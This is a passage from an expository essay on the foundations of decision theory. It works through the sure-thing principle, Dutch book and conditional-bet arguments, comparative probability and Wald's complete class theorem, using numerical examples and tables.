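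These premises imply the sure-thing principle. Suppose a tree starts with a coin toss, where heads leads to a fixed outcome and tails leads to a choice between A and B. By consistency, the agent chooses on tails as it would if it had only ever faced A and B. Suppose it chooses A, so that the tree leads to A on tails and the fixed outcome on heads. By consequentialism, an agent that had to commit before the toss would make the same choice. This reasoning doesn't depend on what the fixed outcome is, so changing that outcome cannot change the choice. The toss is an event node here, with no stated probabilities. If it is a chance node, which has them, the same steps imply independence.

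Each of the two ways to avoid the switch violates one of Hammond's premises. A sophisticated agent ends up with A if it chooses after the toss, but picks B if it has to commit beforehand. That violates consequentialism, because the achievable outcomes are the same in both cases. A resolute agent chooses B after tails but would choose A if offered the same options in isolation, which violates consistency. *On The Independence Axiom* uses the labels almost the other way round. There, dynamic consistency means carrying out one's plans, and consequentialism means considering only what is still possible, so a resolute agent is dynamically consistent but not consequentialist.

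Hammond's reason for accepting the premises is that people can usually change their minds. In *Consequentialist Decision Theory and Utilitarian Ethics* (1992), he points out that real decisions are rarely irrevocable, and that agents who depart from expected utility risk revising their plans even though nothing unforeseen has happened. In his 2022 paper, a plan settles only the agent's next move, and at each later decision the agent follows whatever plan it has then. This seems right for many agents, but resolute agents don't start afresh at each decision, and Hammond's framework excludes them without showing that they lose anything.

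Hammond's 1992 paper assumes that every chance node comes with probabilities, and refers readers to the 1988 paper for the case without them, so it can't be cited to explain where probabilities come from. In the 2022 paper, a tree can end in lotteries even if it contains no chance nodes, but the steps from the premises to the sure-thing principle still work if every final outcome is certain.

Hammond's theorem is also not a dominance theorem in the sense of section 1. He calls an outcome regrettable if the agent's rule for choosing rejects it. He gets completeness by requiring the rule to accept at least one option in every choice, and by counting two options as equally good if the rule accepts both. According to Grilo's page, an agent that found two options incomparable and picked one arbitrarily would behave the same way. So the theorem does not show that a deliberating agent must be able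 to compare everything.

It does, however, rule out some behaviour that one might expect from an agent with incomparable options. Suppose a rule accepts either a teaching job or an office job. It still accepts either when the office job comes with a $100 bonus, but it rejects the office job without the bonus when the bonus is on offer. Consider three trees, each of which offers one job first and leaves the other two for later:

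- If teaching comes first, the agent can't end up in the office without the bonus, because it would reject that option later.
- If the office job without the bonus comes first, an agent that waits may end up teaching or in the office with the bonus.
- If the office job with the bonus comes first, an agent that waits may end up teaching or in the office without the bonus.

The agent can get the same jobs in all three trees, so consequentialism requires the same set of acceptable results in each. The first two trees have the same set only if it consists of the teaching job and the office job with the bonus. The third tree can't have exactly that set, because any rule that lets the agent wait for the teaching job also lets it end up without the bonus. So no rule of this kind satisfies Hammond's premises. This argument needs neither probabilities nor uncertain states.

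Hammond's result is also limited to trees with finitely many states, every one of which must matter to the agent. An agent that satisfies his version of the sure-thing principle therefore cannot be indifferent between an act and another that dominates it, whereas Savage's axioms allow such indifference. The result covers only mistakes that the agent could have predicted from the tree it faces. *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations in Enlivened but Truncated Decision Trees* (Hammond, 2026) deals with agents whose model of the problem leaves something out.

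### From the sure-thing principle to a sum

If an agent satisfies the sure-thing principle, an observer can often describe its preferences as a sum with one term for each state. Write f(s) for the outcome of act f in state s. With n states, the value of the act is

V(f) = v₁(f(1)) + v₂(f(2)) + … + vₙ(f(n)),

and the agent prefers the act with the higher value. Each state has its own value function. The economist Gérard Debreu proved a theorem of this kind in 1960. It requires complete, transitive and continuous preferences, outcomes that can vary continuously, as amounts of money can, and at least three states that matter to the agent.

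An observer can build the value functions by finding changes that the agent considers equal. Suppose tomorrow will bring rain, snow or sunshine, and hold the payment for sunshine fixed. The agent is indifferent between these two acts:

- $10 if it rains and nothing if it snows
- nothing if it rains and $8 if it snows

So going from $0 to $10 for rain is worth as much as going from $0 to $8 for snow. The agent is also indifferent between these two:

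- $25 if it rains and nothing if it snows
- $10 if it rains and $8 if it snows

Raising the payment for rain from $10 to $25 is therefore also worth $8 for snow. If each of these changes counts as one unit and receiving nothing counts as 0, then v(rain, $10) = 1, v(rain, $25) = 2 and v(snow, $8) = 1. Smaller changes give a finer scale. By the sure-thing principle, the payment for sunshine does not affect the comparisons. The observer could also have measured the rain payments against sunshine instead of snow, and by Debreu's theorem the results would agree.

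It matters that there are at least three states. Consider a cautious agent that values an act by adding up its payoffs in dollars and then adding the smallest payoff again. With two states, this agent satisfies the sure-thing principle. If two acts pay the same in one state, it always prefers the act that pays more in the other. But no sum of separate value functions represents its preferences. With three states, the agent violates the principle:

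| Act | Payoffs in the three states | Agent's value |
|---|---|---|
| C | $4, $4, $0 | 8 + 0 = 8 |
| D | $9, $0, $0 | 9 + 0 = 9 |
| C with $100 in the third state | $4, $4, $100 | 108 + 4 = 112 |
| D with $100 in the third state | $9, $0, $100 | 109 + 0 = 109 |

Changing a payoff that C and D share has reversed the agent's preference between them.

Continuity also has to be assumed, because it does not follow from avoiding losses. Hammond describes an agent much like the person in section 2 who would not accept any risk of a week at home. This agent satisfies independence and the sure-thing principle, but no single utility function represents its preferences between lotteries.

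Hammond derives the sum differently from Debreu. He uses lotteries within each state to measure how much the agent values the outcomes there, much as section 2 measured the value of a weekend in the city. This method works even with one or two states and with outcomes that don't vary continuously, but it requires stated chances and, in each state, three outcomes that the agent strictly ranks.

Neither route has produced probabilities yet. Suppose an agent's value functions are 6x if it rains and 4x if it does not, where x is the number of dollars it receives. The agent may consider rain 60% likely and value a dollar equally whether or not it rains. Or it may consider rain 50% likely and value a dollar one and a half times as much when it rains, perhaps because it will need a taxi. It would make the same choices between acts either way. To get from the sum to probabilities, Hammond adds state-independent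 utility, the assumption that an outcome is worth the same in every state.

The sum therefore falls short of the first step in Yudkowsky's plan, because it does not separate the weights from the utilities.

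## When payoffs are already measured: probabilities from bets

The agent from section 3 has value functions of 6x if it rains and 4x if it does not. If an observer already knows that a dollar is worth the same to the agent in either case, the weight on rain must be 0.6. This reverses the procedure in section 2, which used a stated chance to measure a utility, by using known utilities to measure a probability.

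### The coin with weights of 0.6 and 0.7

In the coin example from *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Yudkowsky assumes a person who has "already accepted some previous proof" that they must multiply utilities by weights. With weights of 0.6 on heads and 0.7 on tails, this person trades one apple for a promise of 0.8 apples whichever side lands (section 1). More generally, a promise of k apples on either side has a weighted value of 1.3k, so the person accepts any k above 1/1.3, or about 0.77, and ends up with fewer apples if the accepted k is below 1.

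Weights that add up to less than 1 lead to the opposite mistake. Suppose someone's weights for heads, tails and "anything else" total 0.9. They value a promise of 1.1 apples in every case at only 0.99 apples, so they refuse to trade one apple for it and miss a certain gain of 0.1 apples.

Both examples depend on how the person values the apple they already hold. Keeping it means having one apple on heads and one on tails, which is worth 1.3 under the weights of 0.6 and 0.7. Someone who applied the weights to both options would compare 1.04 with 1.3 and refuse the trade. They would make the same choices as someone with weights of 6/13 and 7/13, which sum to 1. So the loss comes from valuing the same thing in two ways, once as an apple and once as a bet that pays an apple on either side.

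### Prices that avoid a sure loss

The usual version of the argument replaces apples with betting prices. A ticket pays $1 if some event happens and nothing otherwise. The agent names a price at which it will buy or sell any number of these tickets, and a trader decides whether the agent buys or sells. A *Dutch book* is a set of these trades that costs the agent money in every state.

Take two events that cannot both happen, such as a red car winning a race and a blue car winning it. The agent prices a ticket on red at 30 cents, a ticket on blue at 20 cents, and a ticket on "red or blue" at 60 cents. The trader sells the agent the combined ticket and buys the other two from it.

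| Agent's gains and losses | Red wins | Blue wins | Another car wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Red or blue" ticket, bought for $0.60 | +$0.40 | +$0.40 | −$0.60 |
| Red ticket, sold for $0.30 | −$0.70 | +$0.30 | +$0.30 |
| Blue ticket, sold for $0.20 | +$0.20 | −$0.80 | +$0.20 |
| Total | −$0.10 | −$0.10 | −$0.10 |

The payouts cancel, leaving only the difference between the prices. If the combined ticket cost less than 50 cents, the trader would reverse all three trades. So the price of "A or B" must equal the price of A plus the price of B whenever A and B exclude each other. The other laws of probability have simpler proofs. An agent that sets a negative price on a ticket would pay the trader to take it, even though the ticket can only bring the trader money. An agent that prices an event that is sure to happen at anything but $1 will either sell a sure dollar for less than $1 or buy one for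 more.

For the converse, suppose the agent's prices obey the laws of probability. Then every ticket has an expected gain of zero for the agent under these probabilities, whether the agent buys or sells it, and so does any finite collection of tickets. A collection that lost money in every state would have a negative expected gain, so no such collection exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* credits the converse to Lehman and Kemeny, who proved it independently in 1955.

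The theorem is usually named after Bruno de Finetti, an Italian mathematician who identified degrees of belief with betting prices. The main source is de Finetti (1937), *La prévision*. The theorem's general form covers an agent that has priced only some events. The agent's prices avoid a sure loss exactly when some probability defined on all the events agrees with every price the agent has named. An agent that prices only the red ticket, at 30 cents, avoids a sure loss, but many probabilities agree with that one price.

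Whether a bet is a sure loss depends on which states are listed. Suppose an agent has no idea whether a certain 200-digit number is prime, and prices a ticket on "prime" at 50 cents. The answer is the same in every mathematically possible state, so one side of the bet loses 50 cents in all of them, and a trader with a fast computer can find out which side. Yet 50 cents may be a sensible price for someone who cannot do the calculation. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew counts a loss as sure only if it occurs in every state the agent considers possible. On that definition, "prime" and "not prime" are both states, so neither side of the bet is a sure loss.

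The theorem also covers only finite collections of bets. Suppose an agent is certain that someone has picked a whole number and thinks every number is equally likely. For each number, it assigns a price of zero to a ticket that pays a dollar if that number was picked. A trader who took a free ticket on every number would be sure to collect a dollar, but this would require infinitely many trades. De Finetti and Savage both declined to treat such prices as irrational.

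### Conditional bets

A similar argument links the price of a bet to the price of the same bet on a condition. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* supplies the numbers. Suppose that an agent prices three tickets about tomorrow:

- 60 cents for $1 if there is a train strike
- 70 cents for $1 if a meeting is cancelled, with the price refunded if there is no strike
- 20 cents for $1 if there is a strike and the meeting is cancelled

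The trader sells the agent ten each of the strike ticket and the refundable ticket, and buys ten of the joint ticket.

| Trader's gains and losses | No strike | Strike, meeting held | Strike, meeting cancelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten strike tickets, sold | +$6 | −$4 | −$4 |
| Ten refundable tickets, sold | 0 | +$7 | −$3 |
| Ten joint tickets, bought | −$2 | −$2 | +$8 |
| Total | +$4 | +$1 | +$1 |

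The agent therefore loses at least $1 whatever happens. Yudkowsky leaves the general proof as an exercise, but we can see why by building a joint ticket from the other two. Seven-tenths of a strike ticket costs 0.7 × 60 = 42 cents. If there is a strike, it pays 70 cents, exactly enough to buy a refundable ticket that pays $1 if the meeting is cancelled. If there is no strike, the 42 cents are lost. This combination has the same payoffs as the joint ticket, so the agent is selling for 20 cents something it would pay 42 cents to assemble. The joint price has to be the strike price multiplied by the conditional price.

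The agent names all three prices today. They do not determine what it will charge for a ticket on the cancelled meeting after it hears about a strike. It could say 70 cents now and 50 cents then, and today's prices would still be consistent with one another.

The philosopher David Lewis devised a further argument to cover the change. Suppose the agent plans to drop its price to 50 cents if it learns of a strike. The trader sells the agent a refundable ticket for 70 cents and, if there is a strike, buys it back for 50. The agent loses 20 cents if there is a strike and nothing otherwise. The trader also sells the agent a ticket that pays 20 cents if there is a strike, for 12 cents, which the agent considers a fair price. The agent now loses 12 cents whether or not there is a strike.

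This works only because the trader knows the plan. If the agent might move to either 50 or 90 cents, the trader cannot tell today whether to sell the refundable ticket or buy it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, following the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, that the argument at most rules out planning to depart from one's conditional prices, so it does not apply to an agent that has no plan and simply changes its mind.

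The agent must also know what it might learn, and the possibilities must not overlap. Suppose it will hear either that the trains are on strike or that the buses are, when both could be true. Either report raises its price for a ticket on "both are on strike", even if it follows its conditional prices. A trader can buy that ticket from the agent beforehand and sell it back afterwards at a profit. Dmitri Gallow used cases like this to argue that vulnerability to a trader does not distinguish good rules for changing beliefs from bad ones.

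### What the prices take for granted

Dutch book arguments assume that the agent would buy or sell a given bet at the same price, that each extra dollar is worth the same to the agent, and that several bets together are worth the sum of what each is worth alone. An agent with reasonable probabilities and utilities can still violate these assumptions.

Consider an agent with $100 that maximises expected utility, where the utility of having x dollars is √x. It considers rain exactly 50% likely. Offer it a ticket that pays $100 if it rains. At a price of $43.75 it ends up with $156.25 or $56.25, whose square roots are 12.5 and 7.5. The average is 10, which is also the square root of 100, so $43.75 is the most it will pay. A similar calculation shows that it will not sell such a ticket for less than $56.25. It has no single price. An observer who looked only at what it will pay for tickets on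 rain and on no rain would infer weights of 0.4375 each, which add up to 0.875. (Section 8 deals with agents whose separate buying and selling prices come from their beliefs.)

A gap can also arise for reasons unrelated to the value of money. Yudkowsky mentions in a footnote that someone who offers to buy or sell at one price lets better-informed people choose the profitable side. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that a seller gets cash now and may have to pay later, whereas a buyer pays now and waits for any payout.

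It also gives an example in which the value of two bets together isn't the sum of their separate values. A man has $4 and needs $2 for the bus. He would take either of two bets that risk $2 for a chance to win the price of a newspaper, but not both, because if he lost both he would have to walk home.

The car race argument relies heavily on the assumption that two tickets together are worth the sum of their separate values. A ticket on red and a ticket on blue together pay exactly what a ticket on "red or blue" pays. If the agent also values the same payoffs equally under either description, the prices already add up as the theorem requires, and the trader only illustrates the mismatch that arises when they don't.

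The trader is a weak part of the argument for other reasons too. An agent can refuse to bet. It might also meet a generous trader who makes the same trades in reverse, so that prices of 30, 20 and 60 cents give the agent a sure gain of 10 cents. The philosopher Alan Hájek calls this a "Czech book". Many philosophers therefore follow Frank Ramsey, who in 1926 placed the fault in the agent's evaluations, because its choices depend on how someone words the options. This is more convincing than the threat of losing money, but it still assumes that the agent should value bets by multiplying payoffs by its degrees of belief, and a person might have degrees of belief without using them that way.

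### Can constant value come first?

An argument that derives probabilities from the value of money must first establish that value. If the only way to do that uses probabilities, the argument relies on them at an earlier step.

De Finetti's answer was to keep the stakes small. If the ticket pays $1 instead of $100, the agent with $100 would buy it for at most 49.94 cents and sell it for at least 50.06 cents, so the gap almost vanishes. But as Ramsey had already noticed, people cannot be bothered with trifles, so their answers about tiny bets may reveal little. Small stakes also give only an approximation to the exact prices in the theorem.

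Another way is to compare changes, as in section 3. Suppose the agent would accept $8 if it snows in place of the first $10 it gets if it rains, and would accept the same $8 in place of the second $10. Then the second $10 is worth as much to it as the first when it rains. An observer can check this without mentioning probabilities, and so can establish constant value within a state before assigning them. To do this, the observer must assume the sure-thing principle and that there are enough states.

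This still leaves open whether a dollar when it rains is worth as much to the agent as a dollar when it snows. A betting price mixes how likely the agent thinks an event is with how much it would value money if the event happened (section 7). The comparison of changes cannot separate these two factors, and the Dutch book theorem assumes they have already been separated.

One popular remedy is to use lottery tickets as the payoffs. Suppose a fair draw among 100 numbered tickets decides who gets a car, and the agent holds 50 of them. It can give up 6 tickets for a bet that returns 10 if it rains, which would leave it with 54 tickets if it rains and 44 if it does not. If its weight on rain is p, its overall chance of the car with the bet is 0.44 + 0.10p, which equals the original 0.50 when p = 0.6. The agent's attitude to money no longer matters, since every outcome is either the car or no car.

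The remedy works because each ticket gives a stated 1% chance of the car. The agent must accept that the draw is fair and that the weather does not affect it. It must also value each extra ticket equally, and someone with Allais's preferences might not. The hundredth ticket makes the car certain, so that person might give up more for it than for the fifty-first. Deriving the probability of rain from bets for tickets therefore assumes the probabilities in the draw, plus something like independence to ensure that each extra ticket adds the same value.

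### Comparisons instead of prices

Suppose the agent never names a price, but only judges which of two events is more likely and, when offered two tickets for the same prize, takes the one on the more likely event. A single choice of this kind doesn't require measuring money. The agent only has to want the prize equally in every state.

Some sets of judgements still fit no assignment of probabilities. Suppose five horses run a race, and in each row the agent considers the event on the right more likely than the one on the left.

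| Ticket the agent gives up | Ticket it takes instead |
|---|---|
| Horse 4 wins | Horse 1 or 3 wins |
| Horse 2 or 3 wins | Horse 1 or 4 wins |
| Horse 1 or 5 wins | Horse 3 or 4 wins |
| Horse 1, 3 or 4 wins | Horse 2 or 5 wins |

Each horse appears equally often on the left and on the right, so any probability gives the two columns the same total. A probability that fitted all four judgements would give the right-hand column a higher total, so none exists. A trader can exploit this by giving the agent the four tickets on the left and charging a cent to swap each one for the ticket on its right. Whichever horse wins, the agent holds as many winning tickets as before and is four cents poorer.

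The mathematicians Charles Kraft, John Pratt and Abraham Seidenberg published this example in 1959. It settled a question about a simpler rule, that adding the same extra state to two events should not change which is more likely. An agent can make these four judgements without ever breaking that rule.

Thomas Icard's *Pragmatic Considerations on Comparative Probability* (2016) proves the general result that an agent's comparative judgements leave it systematically open to choosing strictly dominated acts if and only if no probability represents them. Choices between tickets with a common prize show why both directions hold. If a probability fits the judgements, each swap raises the expected number of prizes or leaves it unchanged, so a series of swaps cannot leave the agent with fewer prizes in every state. If no probability fits, some collection of swaps leaves the agent with the same number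 of prizes in every state, as in the horse example, or leaves it worse off.

This argument assumes much less than de Finetti's theorem does, but the agent must still judge each swap without regard to the other tickets it holds. Someone who badly wants one prize but has little use for a second would rather spread their tickets over all five horses, and might refuse the later swaps.

The conclusion is also weaker. If an agent considers rain likelier than snow, snow likelier than sunshine, and "snow or sunshine" likelier than rain, its probabilities for rain, snow and sunshine could be 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20, or 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. Both sets give the same ranking of every pair of events. But $10 if it rains has a higher expected payoff than $12 if it snows under the first set and a lower one under the second, so the agent's comparisons don't determine which bet to take.

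### Justifying a set of valuations

A trader isn't essential even when the agent attaches numbers to its options. In *What were you thinking?*, Gilboa and Samuelson (2022) imagine an investment manager who must justify her valuations to a sceptic. Each asset yields a given amount of utility in each state. For each asset a, the manager names a certainty equivalent cₐ, the sure amount of utility she considers as good as the asset. The sceptic asks whether any beliefs could justify all these numbers at once.

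Write xₐ(s) for the utility of asset a in state s. A single probability makes every asset's expected utility equal to its certainty equivalent exactly when there are no numbers λₐ, positive or negative, such that

Σ λₐcₐ > Σ λₐxₐ(s) in every state s.

In words, no combination of assets pays less in every state than it is worth under the manager's valuations. If the assets are tickets that pay 1 or 0, this is de Finetti's theorem for finitely many states and tickets. One half of the proof is that if a probability p fits the valuations, averaging the right-hand side over the states under p gives exactly the left-hand side, so the left-hand side cannot be larger in every state.

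The sceptic may need to look at many valuations together. Suppose there are three states and, for each state, a ticket that yields one unit of utility only in that state. The manager values each ticket at 0.5. Any two of these valuations fit a probability that gives 0.5 to each of their two states and 0 to the third, but all three together fit none, because the probabilities would add up to 1.5.

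Passing the test shows only that some beliefs would justify the valuations. Gilboa and Samuelson point out that some beliefs would make a pre-emptive strike on Mars the best option. The sceptic can rule out such beliefs only by adding valuations that the manager has to accept.

Their main theorem relaxes the demand for a single probability. Consider two states, corresponding to different long-run effects of global warming, and three assets:

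| Asset | Utility in state 1 | Utility in state 2 |
|---|---|---|
| b | 1 | 0 |
| d | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| f | 0 | 1 |

A manager who picks d must value b and f at no more than 0.4 each. No probabilities can justify those values, since the two states' probabilities would then add up to at most 0.8 rather than 1. Refusing both of Elga's bets in section 1 failed for the same reason. The sceptic's proof is that half of b plus half of f pays 0.5 in either state, while the manager values the two halves at no more than 0.4 in total.

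She might reply that nobody knows the probabilities, so she values each asset at its lowest expected utility over a range of them. If she lets the probability of state 1 range from 0.4 to 0.6, she values all three assets at 0.4. The theorem states when some set of probabilities justifies a collection of valuations in this way. The test is the same as before, except that the sceptic may use a negative λ for only one asset. His argument against d uses a negative λ for both b and f, so it is no longer allowed. The restriction suits a manager who thinks that two risky assets can offset each other and so be worth more together than separately.

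Among the three assets, d is not dominated, because b does worse than d in state 2 and f does worse in state 1. But d becomes dominated if the manager can put half of the money into each of b and f, which gives her 0.5 in both states. If she cannot split the money, she could toss a fair coin to decide between b and f. Her expected utility would then be 0.5 in each state, but calculating it relies on the coin's stated chances.

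## When a policy is undominated: the complete class theorem

Gilboa and Samuelson's sceptic needed the manager's valuation of every asset. An observer can also infer probabilities from a single choice, if no available option dominates it. This follows from Wald's complete class theorem from the 1940s, which concerns people deciding how to act on data. In *Complete Class*, Abram Demski (2018) prefers the theorem to Dutch book arguments partly because it involves no trader. One can show an agent its mistake by pointing to a better policy for the decision it actually faces, instead of exploiting it in imaginary bets.

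### The inputs

Suppose a machine is either sound or faulty. Its warning lamp lights 10% of the time if the machine is sound and 80% of the time if it is faulty. The operator sees whether the lamp is lit and then runs the machine or stops it. Running it is worth 10 units of utility if it is sound and 0 if it is faulty. Stopping it is worth 6 either way.

Wald's theorem needs the following inputs:

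- *States*: the machine is sound or faulty.
- *Observations*: the lamp is lit or dark.
- *Likelihoods*: the probability of each observation in each state.
- *Losses*: a number for each action in each state. Lower losses are better, so a utility is a loss with its sign reversed.
- *Policies*: rules that give an action for each observation. A policy may randomise between actions.

Write u(s, a) for the utility of action a in state s, P(x | s) for the likelihood of observation x, and δ(a | x) for the probability that policy δ takes action a after seeing x. The policy's expected utility in state s is

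U(s, δ) = Σₓ P(x | s) Σₐ δ(a | x) u(s, a).

The operator has four policies that do not randomise:

| Policy | Expected utility if sound | Expected utility if faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Always run | 10 | 0 |
| Always stop | 6 | 6 |
| Run only if the lamp is dark | 9.6 | 4.8 |
| Run only if the lamp is lit | 6.4 | 1.2 |

In Wald's sense, one policy dominates another if its expected utility is at least as high in every state and higher in some. Running only if the lamp is dark dominates running only if it is lit, which is the only inadmissible policy of the four.

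A *prior* gives each state a probability before the agent observes anything. The theorem is that, with finitely many states, actions and observations, every admissible policy has the highest expected utility under some prior. An operator who runs the machine only if the lamp is dark acts as if the prior probability that the machine is sound lies between 1/4 and 12/13. Below that range she would do better to always stop, and above it to always run. The problem included the 10% and 80%, but no probability that the machine is sound.

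A class of policies is *complete* if every policy outside it is dominated by some policy inside it. *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions* (Wald, 1947) considers the class of all policies that are best under some prior. Under weak conditions, for any policy outside this class, some policy inside does at least as well in every state, so a statistician loses nothing by looking only at this class.

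### From a choice to a prior

The calculation is simpler without observations. Write (10, 1) for an act worth 10 in state 1 and 1 in state 2, and suppose that the agent chooses (7, 7) when (10, 1) and (1, 10) are also available. If p is the probability of state 1, then (7, 7) is best when

- 7 ≥ 10p + (1 − p), so p ≤ 2/3, and
- 7 ≥ p + 10(1 − p), so p ≥ 1/3.

The choice therefore implies a probability between 1/3 and 2/3. It doesn't single out a number within that range.

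The proof that some prior always fits represents each policy as a point whose coordinates are its expected utilities in each state. Since the agent may randomise, the set of available points is convex, meaning it contains the line segment between any two of its points. Let u be the point for an admissible policy. The points better than u in every state also form a convex set, and no available point lies in that set, because such a point would dominate u.

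By the separating hyperplane theorem, a flat surface (a line, when there are two states) can separate two convex sets that don't overlap. This means there are weights w₁, …, wₙ, not all zero, such that every point better than u has at least as high a weighted sum of utilities as every available point. None of the weights can be negative. If w₁ were, raising a better point's utility in state 1 far enough would push its weighted sum below that of an available point. Dividing the weights by their total gives a prior. Some points better than u are arbitrarily close to u, so no available point can have a higher expected utility than u under this prior.

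For (7, 7), the separating line can have any slope from −2 to −1/2. A line with slope −p/(1 − p) corresponds to a probability p for state 1, so p again ranges from 1/3 to 2/3.

The proof doesn't use the fact that only one state will turn out to be real. Demski points out that one can replace the states with people and the policies with collective decisions. The same proof then gives each person's utility a weight, much as in John Harsanyi's theorem about utilitarianism. Those weights measure how much each person counts, so we need a further argument to interpret the weights on states as probabilities.

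### When every state has positive weight

The proof allows some weights to be zero, and under a prior with zeros, a dominated policy can also maximize expected utility. An agent certain of state 1 finds (5, 0) as good as (5, 5), although (5, 5) dominates it. If the prior gives every state positive weight, a dominated policy never maximizes expected utility, because the policy that dominates it has a higher expected utility.

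With finitely many states, actions and observations, every admissible policy fits a prior of this kind. The set of available points then has finitely many corners and flat sides. Because the sides are flat, the directions in which the agent could move from u without leaving the set form a closed convex cone. Since u is admissible, no direction in the cone raises utility in some states without lowering it in another. There are therefore weights on the states under which no direction in the cone increases the weighted sum of utilities, while every direction that raises utility in some state and lowers it in none does. Raising utility in a single state is one such direction, so every state's weight must be positive.

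This can fail with infinitely many actions, as a reader of *Complete Class* pointed out. Suppose an agent announces a probability of heads and receives a penalty equal to the squared difference between that number and the outcome, counted as 1 for heads and 0 for tails. Announcing 0 is admissible, because every other announcement incurs a penalty on tails. But an agent that gives heads a probability q minimises its expected penalty by announcing q, so announcing 0 is optimal only if q = 0. Demski had made the claim only for finite sets of actions, where he thought it might still be true, but he weakened the theorem in his essay, partly because he didn't know how to prove it.

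The claim can also fail with only two actions if there are infinitely many observations. Suppose a dial shows a number between 0 and 1. In state A all readings are equally likely, while in state B the probability of a reading below c is c². The agent guesses the state and loses 1 unit if wrong. Always guessing B is admissible, because any policy with a positive chance of guessing A will sometimes be wrong in state B. But if A has any positive probability q, guessing A for readings below a small enough c reduces the expected loss from state A by qc and increases the expected loss from state B by only (1 − q)c². So always guessing B is optimal only under a prior that gives A probability zero.

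With infinitely many states, an admissible policy may not be optimal under any prior. Suppose a statistician estimates the centre of a bell curve of known width from one measurement, with a penalty equal to the squared error. Reporting the measurement is admissible, but it would be optimal only under a prior that spreads probability evenly over an infinite line, and such a prior cannot add up to 1.

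*Admissibility is Bayes optimality with infinitesimals* (Duanmu, Roy and Schrittesser, 2021) restores the connection by enlarging the number system to include infinitesimals. An infinitesimal is greater than zero but smaller than every positive ordinary number. The paper shows that a policy is admissible exactly when it is best, among the ordinary policies, under some prior that gives every state a positive probability, possibly an infinitesimal one. In the coin example, let heads have an infinitesimal probability ε. Announcing an ordinary number r then has an expected penalty of r² − 2εr + ε, compared with ε for announcing 0. The difference, r(r − 2ε), is positive for every ordinary r above 0, so announcing 0 has the lowest expected penalty.

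Their theorem doesn't require compactness or continuity, but it still assumes likelihoods and losses. Duanmu and Roy's earlier paper, *On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk* (2016), gives conditions under which ordinary priors suffice. If the state space is compact (as a closed interval is) and each policy's expected loss varies continuously with the state, then a policy minimizes expected loss under some ordinary prior exactly when no other policy beats it by some fixed margin in every state.

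### A choice that only a coin rules out

If (2, 2) replaces (7, 7), no value of p makes it best, because p would have to be both at most 1/9 and at least 8/9. So by the theorem, something must dominate (2, 2). Neither of the other acts does, because each is worth only 1 in one of the states. But tossing a fair coin to choose between them does, because its expected utility is 5.5 in both states.

The coin doesn't have to be fair. If it selects (10, 1) with probability m, the plan's expected utility is 1 + 9m in state 1 and 10 − 9m in state 2. For any m between 1/9 and 8/9, it exceeds 2 in both states.

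The agent never receives 5.5, though. It receives 10 or 1, as one can see by including the coin in the description of the states:

| Plan | State 1, heads | State 1, tails | State 2, heads | State 2, tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose (2, 2) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Take (10, 1) on heads and (1, 10) on tails | 10 | 1 | 1 | 10 |

Neither plan in this table statewise dominates the other. The coin plan dominates only when we average over heads and tails, which requires probabilities for the coin. For the argument to work, the coin must also be independent of the state. If it always landed tails in state 1 and heads in state 2, the agent would always get 1.

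Using the average also assumes that the agent values a gamble on the coin at its expected utility. This already holds if the observer measured the utilities with lotteries, as in section 2. The numbers 1, 2 and 10 then mean that, in either state, the agent prefers an even chance of the outcomes worth 10 and 1 to the outcome worth 2. One can call this statewise dominance if the "outcome" in each state is itself a lottery. The theorem still derives the probability of state 1, but it assumes an agent that already values gambles with stated chances at their expected utility.

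Without a randomising device, (2, 2) is admissible but not optimal under any prior, so the theorem fails. A cautious agent might well choose it. *Choice Structures in Games* (2023) describes an action in a game that is not best under any single probability, but can be best for a player who, like the manager in section 4, ranks actions by their lowest expected utility over a set of probabilities. If the set contains every probability, the lowest expected utility is 2 for (2, 2) and 1 for each of the other two acts.

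### Taking out the assumptions

Demski recognised that a foundation for probability should not begin with likelihoods, measured losses and mixing probabilities. He tried to remove them in turn:

| Assumption removed | Replacement | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihoods | Observation errors become part of the state | Proved, as a special case of the theorem |
| Measured losses | Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, applied within each state | Proved, given their axioms and stated chances |
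| The independence axiom | Coin tosses become part of the state | Sketched |
| The continuity axiom | A theorem by Marcus Pivato | Sketched |
| Mixing probabilities | The coins themselves | Sketched |

Removing the likelihoods is easy, but it weakens the conclusion. If a faulty machine's lamp lights 80% of the time, the faulty state can be split into two, one with the lamp lit and one with it dark. Each state then fixes the observation, so every likelihood is 0 or 1.

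| Policy | Sound, lit | Sound, dark | Faulty, lit | Faulty, dark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run only if the lamp is dark | 6 | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Run only if the lamp is lit | 10 | 6 | 0 | 6 |

The perverse policy of running the machine only if the lamp is lit is now admissible, because it fits a prior under which the lamp usually lights when the machine is sound. We could rule out this policy before only because the problem stated how the lamp behaves. More generally, the more states a problem has, the harder it is for one policy to dominate another. If the list includes a state in which one particular policy earns a fortune and no other policy does, that policy is admissible, however foolish it seems.

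Demski removes the measured losses by starting with a ranking within each state and using von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem to turn it into utilities. The ranking has to cover lotteries and obey all four axioms from section 2. This method also leaves the scale of utility in each state arbitrary, and rescaling the payoffs in one state changes the implied probabilities (section 7).

The coins are the hardest part. Demski proposes to split each state according to how they land, and claims that independence then follows from admissibility, because any violation would allow an improvement without making any state worse. Pivato's theorem is supposed to provide utilities without the continuity axiom, though some of them may be infinite. Actual coins would then do the mixing, so the mixing probabilities would no longer be needed. His essay only sketches these steps and refers to a fuller write-up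 in progress.

The sketch leaves two gaps. First, a violation of independence leads to a dominated plan only under assumptions about how the agent chooses after the coin lands, and a resolute agent doesn't satisfy them (section 3). Second, once the coin is part of the state, the plan that was supposed to rule out (2, 2) no longer dominates it, as the four-column table shows. Assuming that the agent doesn't care which side of the coin pays which prize doesn't close this second gap, because an agent that looks only at the worst possible result satisfies that condition and still prefers a certain 2 to a toss between 10 and 1.

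### If only the ranking is known

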